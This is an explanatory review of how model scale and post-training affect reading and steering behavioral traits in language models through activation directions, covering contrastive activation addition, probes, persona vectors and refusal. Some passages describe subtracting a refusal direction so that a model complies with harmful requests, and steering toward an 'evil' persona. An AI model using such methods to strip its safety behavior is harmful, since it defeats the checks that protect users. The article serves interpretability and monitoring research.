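# How scale and post-training change the steerability of behavioral traits inside language models

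## What does it mean for a trait to be linearly accessible?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Models used as assistants show habits, such as agreeing too readily with users or refusing certain requests, which researchers call behavioral traits. The numbers that a network computes while processing text make up its internal state, and researchers have found that many traits correspond to a direction in the space of possible states. Measuring how far the state lies along that direction can reveal the trait, and pushing the state along it can strengthen or weaken the trait without retraining. A trait is linearly accessible to the extent that a single direction is enough to read or steer it.

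Both uses appeal to people who want to monitor and control AI systems. Whether they keep working depends partly on the model's size and the training that turns it into an assistant, which developers change often.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats. Nearly all current models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. The model first turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). Each layer then takes the current vectors as input, computes a new vector for each token's position and adds it to the one already there. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the total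 into next-token probabilities.

The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Llama 2 7B Chat, a 2023 Meta model that many steering studies use, has 32 layers and 4,096 dimensions. What one layer writes stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it, so a vector added at layer 13 is still there for layer 14 and beyond. The individual coordinates need not mean anything. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space, along with the matrices that interact with it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. This is one reason to look for directions instead of single coordinates. An activation, written *h* below, is the value of the residual stream at one layer and token position.

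### From base model to assistant

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token over a huge amount of text. The resulting base model continues text without really answering anyone. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), Llama 3.1 405B Base receives the start of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It names George W. Bush, then continues with scraps of web text about executive orders and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has been post-trained, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

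Post-training covers everything between those two behaviors. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which keeps the next-token objective but applies it only to example answers, so the model learns the question-and-answer format. Preference training comes next and works on whole responses. In its classic form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers and a separate reward model learns to predict their choices. The language model then generates its own answers and becomes more likely to produce the kind that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs of answers. A newer stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, replaces human preferences with a check that a program can run, such as whether the answer to a math problem is correct.

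Researchers disagree about how deeply post-training changes the network. Lambert favors what he calls the elicitation theory, that post-training mostly amplifies behavior already in the base model. If he is right, many trait directions should exist before post-training and survive it. But he expects the theory to hold only for light post-training, because reinforcement learning is taking a growing share of training compute. DeepSeek R1, an early reasoning model, used 147,000 GPU hours for reinforcement learning, about 5% of what pretraining used, and the share has been rising since.

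### Deriving a direction

To find a trait direction, a researcher needs text that shows the trait and text that does not, as alike as possible in every other way. The standard recipe is contrastive activation addition (CAA), which Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues introduced in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023). They took multiple-choice questions with two answers, one showing the trait and one showing its opposite. One question, for example, asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang. Consenting counts as corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction. Each question yields two prompts, identical except for the answer letter at the end. The researchers recorded the residual stream at that letter, subtracted one activation from the other, and averaged over hundreds of questions. Since an average of differences equals a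 difference of averages, the result is

v = mean(h with trait) − mean(h without trait)

This is the difference in means. Anything the two prompts share, such as the topic and the wording, cancels out, but any other systematic difference between them stays in the vector. If the trait-showing answer were always "A", for example, the vector would partly encode the letter. Subtler contamination is harder to rule out because a model represents more features than its activations have dimensions, so the features overlap. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) warns that a direction estimated from limited data can pick up factors that happen to occur alongside the trait.

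Suppose the residual stream has only two dimensions, and a researcher records three answers with the trait and three without it.

| Answer | Activation h | Score along v |
|---|---|---|
| With trait | (2, 3) | 3.6 |
| With trait | (6, 7) | 9.2 |
| With trait | (7, 8) | 10.6 |
| Without trait | (0, 0) | 0.0 |
| Without trait | (2, 1) | 2.0 |
| Without trait | (4, 5) | 6.4 |

The first group averages (5, 6) and the second (2, 2), so v = (3, 4), which has length 5. The last column is for the next step.

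### Reading and steering

We read the trait by projecting an activation h onto v, which means multiplying the two coordinate by coordinate, adding the products, and dividing by the length of v. If h = (2, 3) and v = (3, 4), the score is (6 + 12) / 5 = 3.6. A higher score means more of the trait. A simple classifier that reads a property from activations like this is called a probe. Projection onto v is about the simplest probe. Others, such as logistic regression, search for the direction that best separates the two groups.

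The usual grade for a probe is AUROC, the chance that a random example with the trait scores above a random example without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The example with the trait scores higher in eight of the table's nine possible comparisons. In the other it scores 3.6 against 6.4, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. The test examples have to be new, because a direction looks better on the data that produced it. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) picked out the single neurons that responded most selectively to a concept. In a representative model, their measured selectivity fell from about 6 to about 2 on new examples.

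Steering uses the same vector in the other direction, by adding a multiple of it to the activation while the model runs:

h ← h + αv

With α = 1, the trait-free activation (2, 1) becomes (5, 5). Its score rises from 2.0 to 7.0, well inside the range of the answers that show the trait. A negative α lowers the score. The formula allows larger values, but α = 10 would move the activation to (32, 41), far from anything in the table, and later layers would have to process an input unlike any in training.

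Panickssery and colleagues added their vectors at every token position after the user's prompt. They tested every layer and found that steering worked best at or near layer 13 in Llama 2 7B Chat. The model praised a plan to eat only dessert at every meal when they added twice the sycophancy vector, and advised against it when they subtracted the same amount. They could also use the vectors to detect traits. In an answer declining to help hack an Instagram account, phrases of refusal scored high on the refusal vector, while the words describing the hack scored low.

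The results for the 13-billion-parameter version are less uniform than these examples suggest. Across 50 test questions on corrigibility, the average probability of the answer showing the trait was 0.57 without steering, 0.83 with the vector added and 0.45 with it subtracted. For sycophancy, the corresponding averages were 0.63, 0.60 and 0.56, so adding the vector made the model slightly less sycophantic on this test. A direction that steers free conversation in one model may have little effect on multiple-choice answers in another.

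### Why raw coefficients do not compare

Adding each model's trait vector with α = 1 and seeing which model changes more is an unsound comparison, because α doesn't measure how large the added vector is relative to the residual stream. The residual stream vector generally gets longer from layer to layer as more outputs are added to it, and its length differs between models. The trait vectors also differ in length.

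A better measure is relative strength:

relative strength = length of αv / typical length of h at that layer

In a hypothetical example, a vector of length 8 is 10% as long as one model's residual stream, which has length 80, but only 4% as long as another's, which has length 200. The same vector therefore gives the first model a relative push 2.5 times as large. Layers within a single model can differ this much too. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) measured a residual stream length of about 75 at layer 22 and about 188 at layer 24 of a 2-billion-parameter model.

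Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, takes the typical length to be the average over unsteered activations at the layer. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) instead scales the push to the length of each token's own activation, so a setting of 0.1 means a push one tenth as long as that activation. Either choice makes steering strengths comparable across layers and models, and helps show when a push is too large. In a vision-language model from the Qwen family, *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) reports emotion directions with lengths between 33 and 59, and residual streams with lengths of roughly 244 to 391. A push as long as the residual stream would therefore be about seven times as long as any contrast in the data.

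Ignoring the length of a steering vector relative to the residual can produce a spurious scaling law. Wu and colleagues built directions for concepts such as Paris in Qwen3 models of different sizes and steered with the raw vectors. The ratio of vector length to residual length varied between 0.12 and 0.27 across sizes, with no regular pattern. With a fixed coefficient and layer and a simple measure of success, steering seemed to grow steadily stronger from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Correcting any one of the units, the measure of success, or the choice of layer and strength was enough to remove the significant trend, although the data are still consistent with a moderate rise. The study tested concepts rather than behavioral traits, but the same arithmetic applies to both.

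Wu and colleagues also found that the effect of steering first rises with strength and then falls as the output degrades, and that it depends sharply on the layer. A fair comparison between models therefore requires searching over both strength and layer in each model, even when strength is expressed in relative terms.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The usual reason for expecting a trait to have a direction is the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) compares a strong version, in which every feature that a network uses is a direction, with a weak version, in which some are.

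The strong version, that all features are linear, is false. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) showed that models represent the days of the week in a circle, which doesn't fit on a single line. Other studies have found numbers arranged along a spiral. The weak version, that some features are linear, is too loose for any counterexample to refute, because a nonlinear feature can always be counted as one of the exceptions.

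Lee and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is well defined only for a stated model, layer, feature and dataset. Changing only how the feature is defined can change the result. In a small network trained on records of the board game Othello, probes reached only 62% to 75% accuracy when classifying the stone on a square as black or white, but 99% when classifying it as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent.

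A model's activations for the days of the week lie in a circle, but seven separate states fit the evidence better than a continuous ring. On a continuous ring, points between Monday and Tuesday should mean something, perhaps late on Monday. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved a model's activations around the circle in equal steps, starting from an early layer, and found that the output barely changed near each day and then changed quickly in between. Mentioning a clock time shifted an activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighboring days lie 44 to 60 degrees apart. Calling the day "very rainy" shifted it about as much as mentioning a time. So moving along a smooth shape drawn through activations doesn't necessarily change behavior smoothly.

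The most direct test of linear accessibility for a behavioral trait concerns refusal. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) tested how many directions are needed to control it. They required that adding the directions make a model refuse harmless requests, that removing them from the activations make it stop refusing, and that the text stay coherent in both cases. For refusals triggered by a model's safety training, one direction was enough, and several different directions worked about equally well. But even five directions together did not reliably control refusal in general contexts, such as when a model instructed to refuse everything declines to explain nuclear fission. The study covers only two models, of 3 and 8 billion parameters, and a better search might find directions that its methods missed. Still, it shows that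 "refusal" can refer to two behaviors with quite different geometry.

Curvature also complicates steering. *Curveball Steering* (2026) found that the best steering direction in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model depends on the starting point in activation space. This tended to be clearer for behavioral traits such as corrigibility and power-seeking than for tone, such as humor or rudeness. *PersonaManifold* (2026) describes a similar problem with personas, the characters a model can play. For some pairs of personas, the straight line between them crosses regions where no observed persona lies, and the model becomes incoherent there. For other pairs, the straight line works as well as the curved path.

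A single direction is best treated as an approximation that fits some traits well and others badly. If a direction's measured effect changes with model size or post-training, the trait itself may have become stronger or weaker. A single direction may also have become a better or worse approximation of the trait.

### What can change with scale and post-training

A trait's readability and steerability need not change together. Readability is how well a linear probe recovers the trait from activations, usually measured as AUROC on new examples. Steerability is how far adding the direction changes the trait in the model's output. Lee and colleagues similarly distinguish forming a representation from using it. A probe can show that information is present in the activations, but only an intervention can show that the rest of the network relies on it. Readability and steerability may well be connected,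 though. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) found steering more reliable for behaviors whose examples separate better along the steering direction, but tested this in only one 7-billion-parameter model.

Steerability also depends on a model's baseline behavior. If a chat model already refuses nearly every harmful request, adding a refusal vector can raise its refusal rate on those requests by almost nothing, however effective the vector is, but subtracting the vector can lower the rate a great deal. A base model's refusal rate may have room to move both up and down. Comparing the two models only by the change in refusal rate would confuse the vector's effectiveness with how much each model's rate could change.

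The usable range is the span of strengths at which steering changes the trait without doing unacceptable damage to coherence or ability. Panickssery and colleagues kept their multipliers small because larger ones made the text worse. Raj fixes in advance how much accuracy a model may lose on general tests (1, 3 or 5 percentage points), then looks for the largest change in behavior within that limit. One model could respond strongly to weak steering but break down at slightly higher strengths, while another responds weakly but still works at strengths many times higher. Which of the two is easier to steer depends on how much damage is acceptable.

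## Is a trait that can be read also one that can be steered?

A trait that can be read can often be steered too, but a good probe is weak evidence that it can, since later layers may not use the information the probe reads. Studies of whether readability predicts steerability have reached opposite conclusions, largely because they measured different things.

### Why reading and steering can come apart

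Suppose a layer has two coordinates, h = (t + n, n), where t is the strength of a trait and n is the formality of the text. The best probe for the trait has direction (1, −1), which subtracts the second coordinate from the first and leaves exactly t.

Steering with that direction changes the activation to (t + n + 1, n − 1), which is what the layer would hold for a text with trait strength t + 2 and formality n − 1. This makes the text less formal as well as strengthening the trait. If formality is equally common in both groups of examples, the difference in means points along (1, 0), which raises t and leaves n unchanged. But this direction is a worse probe for the trait, because projecting the activation onto it gives t + n. So the best direction for reading a trait can differ from the best one for steering it, even when everything is linear.

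Real models show the same divergence. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, sorted wrong medical answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model into three kinds using two sets of directions, one computed from differences in means and the other taken from a trained classifier. The two sets were about equally accurate, at 51.5% and 51.2%, but the cosine similarity between them was only 0.23 to 0.54, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones.

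The difference in means steers better than the classifier's direction in some models but not others. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, used both to steer three small models toward 150 concepts. They counted an attempt as successful if the answer was coherent and showed the concept. The difference in means succeeded more often in a Qwen model (19% against 11%), while the classifier's direction succeeded slightly more often in a Gemma model (23% against 22%) and a Llama model (18% against 16%).

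A probe can also succeed by reading something other than the trait. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) warns of this for its own sycophancy probes. Sycophantic and sincere agreement both echo the user, so a probe that detects the echo could score well without telling them apart. Braun found that trained classifiers separated the two groups of activations with little overlap, even for behaviors that steered badly, but measured this on the same 1,000 activations used to train the classifiers. In 4,096 dimensions, a linear classifier can almost always separate 1,000 points into two groups, however those points are labeled.

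### Output alignment

Even when a probe reads the right information, adding its direction to the activations may not change the output, because the rest of the network may not use it. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) proposes a way to check this without training a probe. The method uses the logit lens, which applies the model's final normalization and output matrix to the residual stream at an earlier layer. These steps normally turn the last layer's residual stream into token scores. Applied earlier, they show which token the model would produce if it skipped the remaining layers.

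Billa's main measure, A_lin, is the accuracy of these early answers:

A_lin(layer) = share of prompts whose correct next token scores highest at that layer

For "2 + 5 =", the layer counts as correct only if "7" scores higher than every other token in the vocabulary. A second measure, A_mlp, also captures information in a less direct form. Billa trains a small nonlinear network to adjust the activation, then applies the same output matrix and measures accuracy again. Together, the two measures define three regimes.

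| Regime | A_mlp | A_lin | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Low | Low | No steering method works |
| Present but not output-aligned | High | Low | Difference in means fails, nonlinear methods may work |
| Output-aligned | High | High | Difference in means works |

A concept can move from one regime to another between earlier and later layers. For arithmetic in Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, A_mlp was 0.88 and A_lin was zero at layer 18. At layer 23, A_mlp was 0.89 and A_lin was 0.69. In a separate test, Billa tried to steer the same model from London to Paris. The vector had no effect at the middle layer, where A_lin was zero. When it was applied at layer 22, the model completed "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France".

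If the path from a layer to the output is roughly linear, the token scores for h + v are about the scores for h plus the scores for v alone. Steering then raises the target word only if v, passed through the output matrix, gives that word a high score. In Gemma 2 2B, the target word for the continents vector ranked third in the vocabulary by v's scores alone, and steering worked well. The target word for the odd and even numbers vector ranked below 13,000th out of about 256,000 tokens, and steering had almost no effect, although A_lin for that concept was a moderate 0.27.

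The accuracy of ordinary probes did not reliably indicate where steering would work. Logistic regression classified the concepts with more than 93% accuracy at every layer of Gemma 2 2B, including early layers where steering had no effect. For sequences such as the days of the week, steering at the layer where the probe was most accurate raised the target's probability by 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the best layer for steering. The gap was smaller for arithmetic, with increases of 0.113 and 0.130.

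To compare concepts fairly, Billa built families of prompts with two possible answers each, such as Europe or Asia, and kept their templates and sizes similar. Across 24 families, the rank correlation between a concept's highest A_lin and its largest steering effect was between 0.86 and 0.91 in five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Part of this correlation arises because concepts with an A_lin near zero hardly steer at all. Among families with an A_lin above 0.1, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in Pythia 2.8B and Gemma 2 2B but stayed between 0.84 and 0.93 in the other three models.

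Depth is another possible confounder, because both A_lin and the effect of steering tend to rise toward the later layers. Billa checked this with five broader families, comparing layers within Gemma 2 2B. The pooled correlation was 0.78. Controlling for depth gave a partial correlation of 0.51, which is still a real relationship but much weaker than the headline figures.

Billa also compared five sizes of Pythia, a family of open base models.

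| Parameters | Mean highest A_lin | Families above 0.1 | Mean steering effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 0.055 | 5 of 23 | 0.011 |
| 410 million | 0.075 | 6 of 23 | 0.038 |
| 1 billion | 0.087 | 7 of 23 | 0.022 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.111 | 9 of 23 | 0.030 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.118 | 9 of 23 | 0.037 |

Billa calls the families above 0.1 steerable. The number of steerable concepts, as predicted from A_lin rather than counted from successful interventions, rises from 5 to 9 of 23 and levels off after 2.8 billion parameters. The measured effect is 3.4 times as large in the biggest model as in the smallest, but it doesn't rise steadily, since the 410-million-parameter model already matches the biggest one. The test adds each difference vector at its own length, so some of the variation may come from differences in relative strength.

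More importantly, these are factual concepts with one-word answers. Sycophancy has no single correct next token, so A_lin doesn't directly apply to it. Billa's one behavioral example is refusal in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, for which Billa replaced A_lin with a measure of how well the refusal direction separates harmful from harmless prompts. In the first three layers, that direction classified 65% to 88% of the prompts correctly, yet steering there did not reduce refusal. At layer 13 of 16, where separation was perfect, subtracting the direction made the model comply. This fits the idea that steering works at some depths and not others, but it doesn't test output alignment.

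### Steering without output alignment

Not every kind of steering vector needs output alignment. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) studied vectors that represent tasks, such as giving a country's capital or the past tense of a verb. Nadaf subtracted the mean activation on bare prompts from the mean activation on prompts with worked examples, then added the difference to the activations on new bare prompts. The study covered 72 combinations of 12 tasks and six models.

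Nadaf expected to find tasks where the logit lens could read the answer but the vector did not steer the model. Only 3 of the 72 combinations did this. In 10, steering worked although the logit lens could not find the answer at any layer. On the capitals task with the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, adding the vector at layer 4 gave 88% accuracy. Without steering, the right answer was among the logit lens's top ten tokens for at most 5.6% of prompts at any layer. A trained nonlinear probe recovered some of the missing information in only 5 of those 10 cases.

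The difference between the two studies' vectors helps reconcile their results. Billa contrasts prompts that have different answers, so the vector has to carry something like "Spanish" to the output. Nadaf contrasts prompts with and without a demonstrated task, so the vector carries something closer to "name the capital". Later layers then find the answer, a step that Billa's linear approximation leaves out. Nadaf's vectors worked best when added early, often 20 or more layers before any answer became visible.

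A vector for sycophancy or refusal is probably more like an instruction than an answer, because it has to affect many different words across a whole response. Panickssery and colleagues' vectors worked best around layer 13 of 32, whereas the factual concepts in Billa's transformer models typically had an A_lin of zero for the first 70% to 80% of the layers. So a low A_lin at a middle layer doesn't mean a trait vector will fail there. Billa's broader point still holds, because a vector has to affect the output somehow, but the output matrix alone doesn't show every way it can do so.

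### Does better separation predict better steering?

For behavioral traits, researchers have mostly used a different predictor of steerability, the separation between activations with and without the trait. Bas and Novak (2025) tested it in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* by steering Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviors, including personality traits, deception, pirate speech, writing in capital letters and imitating Marie Curie. They found no detectable correlation (−0.045) between separation and the strength of the trait in the steered answers.

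*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* reports the opposite. It covers 38 multiple-choice datasets on personas, truthfulness and safety, in six post-trained models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. Its best predictor is a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = (length of v)² / (total variance with the trait + total variance without it)

A group's total variance is the sum of its variances over all coordinates. SNR correlated with steerability at 0.69 to 0.82, depending on the model. The correlation was at least as strong in the smaller model of each family as in the larger one, except in Gemma, where it was 0.01 weaker. Braun's results on 36 datasets suggest the same.

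| | Bas and Novak | *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* | Braun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | One | Six | One |
| Layers | Layer 15 | Many layers | Layer 13 |
| Separation | Difference between the groups, not scaled by spread | Squared distance divided by variance | Distance along v divided by spread |
| Outcome | Judge's score for the trait in written answers | Change in preference between two answers as strength rises | Change in preference between two answers |
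| Finding | No correlation | Strong correlation | Significant correlation |

The first difference is that SNR, unlike the raw distance (the length of v), takes spread into account. In the previous section's example with six answers, v has length 5 and the two variances add up to 16.7, so SNR is 25 / 16.7 = 1.5. If every answer lay twice as far from its group's average, v would still have length 5, but the variances would quadruple and SNR would fall to about 0.4.

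Noise can lengthen a vector. With n independent examples in each group, the expected squared length of the estimated vector is the true squared length plus the total variance divided by n. A long vector can therefore reflect a strong trait or a noisy estimate. Consistent with this, Bas and Novak found that as they used more examples, the raw difference between the groups shrank while steering improved. They also define their separation measure inconsistently, as a difference in activations in one passage and a difference in trait scores in another.

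The studies also measure different outcomes. Bas and Novak correlated separation with the absolute trait score after steering, not with the change from the unsteered model. A trait that the model already shows would score high even if the vector did nothing. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) classifies such traits separately, calling a trait natural if it scores at least 70 out of 100 without steering and steering adds no more than 10 points. Bas and Novak report an average score of 90.8 for steered personality traits, compared with 87.9 when they simply prompted the same model to show them. Without the unsteered scores, we can't tell how much of the 90.8 is due to the vectors.

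Their behaviors were also much more varied. Steered imitations of public figures averaged 51.4, compared with 89.1 for prompting, perhaps because sounding like Marie Curie takes biographical knowledge that a single vector doesn't supply. Such differences could hide any effect of separation. Billa ran into a similar problem. Across the five broad families, which differed in format and number of possible answers, the correlation between A_lin and steering was only 0.18 and not significant. The strong result appeared once the families had a common format.

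The positive result also has weaknesses. The study measures steerability as the change in preference per unit of the multiplier, and a longer vector gives a bigger push per unit. SNR also depends on the vector's length, so SNR and steerability would correlate to some extent whatever the model did. Length can't be the whole explanation, because SNR predicted steering better than length alone in five of the six models on the persona datasets. The correlation was 0.74 after controlling for either the dataset or the layer, although the rank correlation fell to 0.56 after controlling for the dataset. Braun's support is not fully independent, because both studies took persona questions from the same collection.

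On balance, separation relative to spread usefully predicts how far a vector shifts a choice between two fixed answers. It is not yet clear whether it also predicts how well the vector steers open conversation. A direct test would measure SNR for behaviors as varied as Bas and Novak's and score how much written answers change from baseline.

Braun's work also suggests why separation along v matters. For each pair of examples, Braun compared the difference between the two activations with the steering vector, which is the average of these differences. The vector steered reliably when the differences pointed in similar directions, but when they disagreed, they partly cancelled in the average. A typical difference was about twice as long as the vector in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable ones. Even when steering works on average, it can fail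 on many individual questions. It had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of test questions overall, and on between 3% and 50% in individual datasets.

*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* adds a simulation in which the true direction is known. SNR had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the estimated vector matched the true one, and almost no correlation with how much the features overlapped in general. A low SNR may therefore reflect a poor estimate of a usable direction, which better data could fix. It may also mean that the trait has no single direction to estimate.

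### Sycophancy and other hard cases

How well sycophancy can be steered depends heavily on which direction is used and where it is applied. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) built separate difference-in-means vectors for sycophantic agreement, sincere agreement and flattery. In three models of 4 to 30 billion parameters, each vector changed the corresponding behavior with little effect on the other two. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) steered with probe directions instead and got better results in attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, than in the residual stream. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) found no usable direction for a related behavior, giving way when a user pushes back.

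Being able to tell two behaviors apart in a model's activations also doesn't guarantee that steering can change one without the other. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), sycophantic and factual agreement occupied different regions of activation space, but the steering direction overlapped about equally with the main directions of variation in each (a ratio of 0.94). A monitor might therefore distinguish the two kinds of agreement, while steering against sycophancy might also make the model less willing to agree with true statements.

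Liu describes a clearer failure to steer, although it concerns wrong answers rather than a behavioral trait. The model usually got certain medical questions right but sometimes reasoned its way to a wrong answer. A probe distinguished these errors from others with 71.6% accuracy, but none of the 29 steering setups corrected them, although the same code did steer refusal. About 88% of the error direction overlapped with a general difference between right and wrong answers, and steering along that shared part cut accuracy by 12.1 percentage points. Liu concludes that the signal is entangled with the computation needed to answer at all.

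The probe was weak, since always guessing the more common class would have scored 66.7%. Liu cites stronger examples, including work by Basu and colleagues in which probes detected hazards in medical cases with an AUROC of 0.98, but four kinds of intervention could not use that information. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) likewise tried seven ways of using a readable signal of success to improve answers, and none worked consistently in its small tests. Correct answers may be harder to steer than traits, because pushing a model toward "correct" doesn't supply the answer.

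A readable signal can still be useful when steering fails. Liu used a related probe to decide which answers to withhold. The probe beat five standard measures of uncertainty, though its AUROC on new questions was a modest 0.61. Monitoring only requires a signal that tracks the behavior. But an accurate probe for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to detect that it is being tested, may read information that has no effect on the model's behavior.

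There is no good substitute for testing whether a vector controls a trait by applying it and checking the response. Fan and colleagues found a way to do this without generating the full answer. They steered the model, let it write up to six tokens, and compared its activations with those of the unsteered model on the same text. A classifier used these comparisons to predict whether the full answer would show too little of the concept, succeed, or become incoherent. On concepts absent from its training data, it scored about 0.7 on macro-F1 (an accuracy measure averaged over the three outcomes, where 1 is perfect). Unlike a probe on unsteered activations, the classifier uses information about how the model responds to steering.

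## When do trait directions form, and how does each training stage change their effect?

Some developers publish checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at many points during training. Researchers can extract a trait direction from each checkpoint and steer with it to see when steering starts to work. In OLMo-3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, directions for three traits already worked after about 0.2% of pretraining. Post-training then changed how strongly the model responded to them, and the change depended on the trait.

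### Extracting persona vectors from a base model

The OLMo-3 result comes from *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026), which tracks four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) across 17 pretraining checkpoints. It uses persona vectors, which are trait directions extracted from text the model itself writes.

The original persona vector method instructs an assistant to show the trait. Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so Moskvoretskii and colleagues instead described a character called Alex, who is bent on causing harm in one version and has a strong ethical compass in the other. The prompt then opens a situation, such as Alex finding a neighbor's lost wallet full of cash, and the model continues the text. A judge model, GPT-4.1-mini, scores each continuation from 0 to 100 for the intended character and for coherence.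 The persona vector is the difference in mean activations between the two versions, using only continuations that score above 50 for both character and coherence. In clear-cut comparisons, human raters agreed with the judge 91% of the time.

Each checkpoint is then steered at the same strength relative to its own residual stream. At a strength of 0.5, the added vector is half as long as the average residual stream vector at that layer. The reported effect is the increase in the judge's trait score over the unsteered model, measured on 20 new situations with ten continuations each.

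### Usable directions within 13 billion tokens

At 4.2 and 8.4 billion tokens, the model's text was either incoherent or didn't show the traits, so vectors could not be extracted. At 12.6 billion tokens, vectors for three of the four traits worked. The table shows the effect of steering selected checkpoints with their own vectors, in points out of 100.

| Pretraining tokens | Evil | Sycophantic | Impolite | Humorous |
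|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.6 billion | +9.7 | +12.1 | +16.9 | No vector |
| 83.9 billion | +18.6 | +7.6 (not significant) | +25.6 | +5.3 |
| 415 billion | +15.6 | +42.5 | +27.1 | +4.7 |
| 2.97 trillion | +17.6 | +13.6 | +25.4 | +8.2 |
| 6.03 trillion | +10.7 | +36.2 | +42.2 | +5.7 |
| 6.08 trillion (final) | +16.5 | +16.2 | +38.1 | +5.3 |

Moskvoretskii and colleagues estimate that trait directions form within the first 0.22% of pretraining. They may form even earlier, since the method can't detect them until the model writes fluently. Steering with these directions had 3 to 10 times the effect of steering with random directions of the same strength or with vectors computed after shuffling the labels, both of which had effects near zero. This suggests that the effects are not just a result of disturbing the network.

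The effect doesn't grow steadily after the onset. The sycophancy effect fell from 36 to 16 points between the last two checkpoints, which are less than 1% of pretraining apart. A difference of 10 or 20 points between two training stages could therefore be ordinary variation between checkpoints.

The same experiment on Apertus-8B, an open multilingual model, gave similar results but can't confirm the early onset, because the model's first available checkpoint comes at 210 billion tokens, or 1.4% of pretraining. The evil and impolite vectors already worked at that checkpoint, while the sycophancy vector first had a significant effect at 630 billion tokens.

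### Early directions in the finished model

The earliest OLMo-3 vectors only partly match the vectors for the same traits at the end of pretraining. Their cosine similarity is about 0.3, compared with a typical magnitude of about 0.02 for two random directions in 4,096 dimensions. The similarity rises steadily through pretraining, changing most early on. As training goes on, harm done for pleasure also becomes more common in the texts used to extract the evil vector.

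Vectors with a low cosine similarity can still affect behavior in similar ways. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted evil vectors from dialogues and stories as well as character descriptions. The three vectors had pairwise cosines below 0.5, yet each raised evil scores on all three kinds of text, though one of the nine effects fell just short of significance. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) argues more generally that different vectors can have equivalent behavioral effects, so there may be no single true direction to converge on.

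Forward transfer means using a direction found in a base model on its post-trained descendant. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that vectors from very early pretraining still steer the fully post-trained model, but their tables support this much better for some traits than for others.

| Base vector applied to the final post-trained OLMo-3 | Evil | Sycophantic | Impolite |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 12.6 billion tokens | +0.1 | +4.7 | +0.8 (not significant) |
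| From 2.97 trillion tokens | +4.8 | +11.1 | +6.3 |
| From the final base checkpoint | +11.3 | +7.1 | +9.6 |

The earliest sycophancy vector keeps a good part of the effect. The earliest evil vector has a statistically significant effect, but at 0.09 points it is too small to be useful in practice. No impolite vector from before 2.97 trillion tokens, about halfway through pretraining, has a significant effect. In Apertus, too, impolite vectors transfer strongly only from about 3 trillion tokens, although that is just a fifth of its longer pretraining run. An early direction can therefore work well in the checkpoint that produced it but poorly in the finished model.

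### Why does anger become steerable so late in CrystalCoder?

She, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?*, report that steering began to work much later. They steered checkpoints of CrystalCoder, another open model of about 7 billion parameters, toward six emotions. Steering toward anger had no notable effect until about 68% of pretraining, then quickly became effective. The model could express anger when prompted well before that point. Fear also became steerable relatively early. Sadness, surprise and disgust came later, and control over them was still weak at the end of pretraining.

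The conflict looks larger in percentages than in tokens because the training runs differ in length. In CrystalCoder, 15,000 steps make up 7% of training, and each step processes 2,112 sequences of 2,048 tokens. The onset for anger is therefore at about 630 billion tokens, or somewhat more if the percentages leave out an earlier phase of training. The gap is about 50-fold in tokens, compared with more than 300-fold in percentages. That is still large, but the experiments also differ in almost every other respect.

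| | Moskvoretskii and colleagues | She and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the direction | Text the model writes in character | Last token of a prompt describing an emotional scene |
| Calculation | Difference in means | First principal component of the differences |
| Strength | Scaled to the residual stream, one layer | Fixed multiplier of 40, top ten layers |
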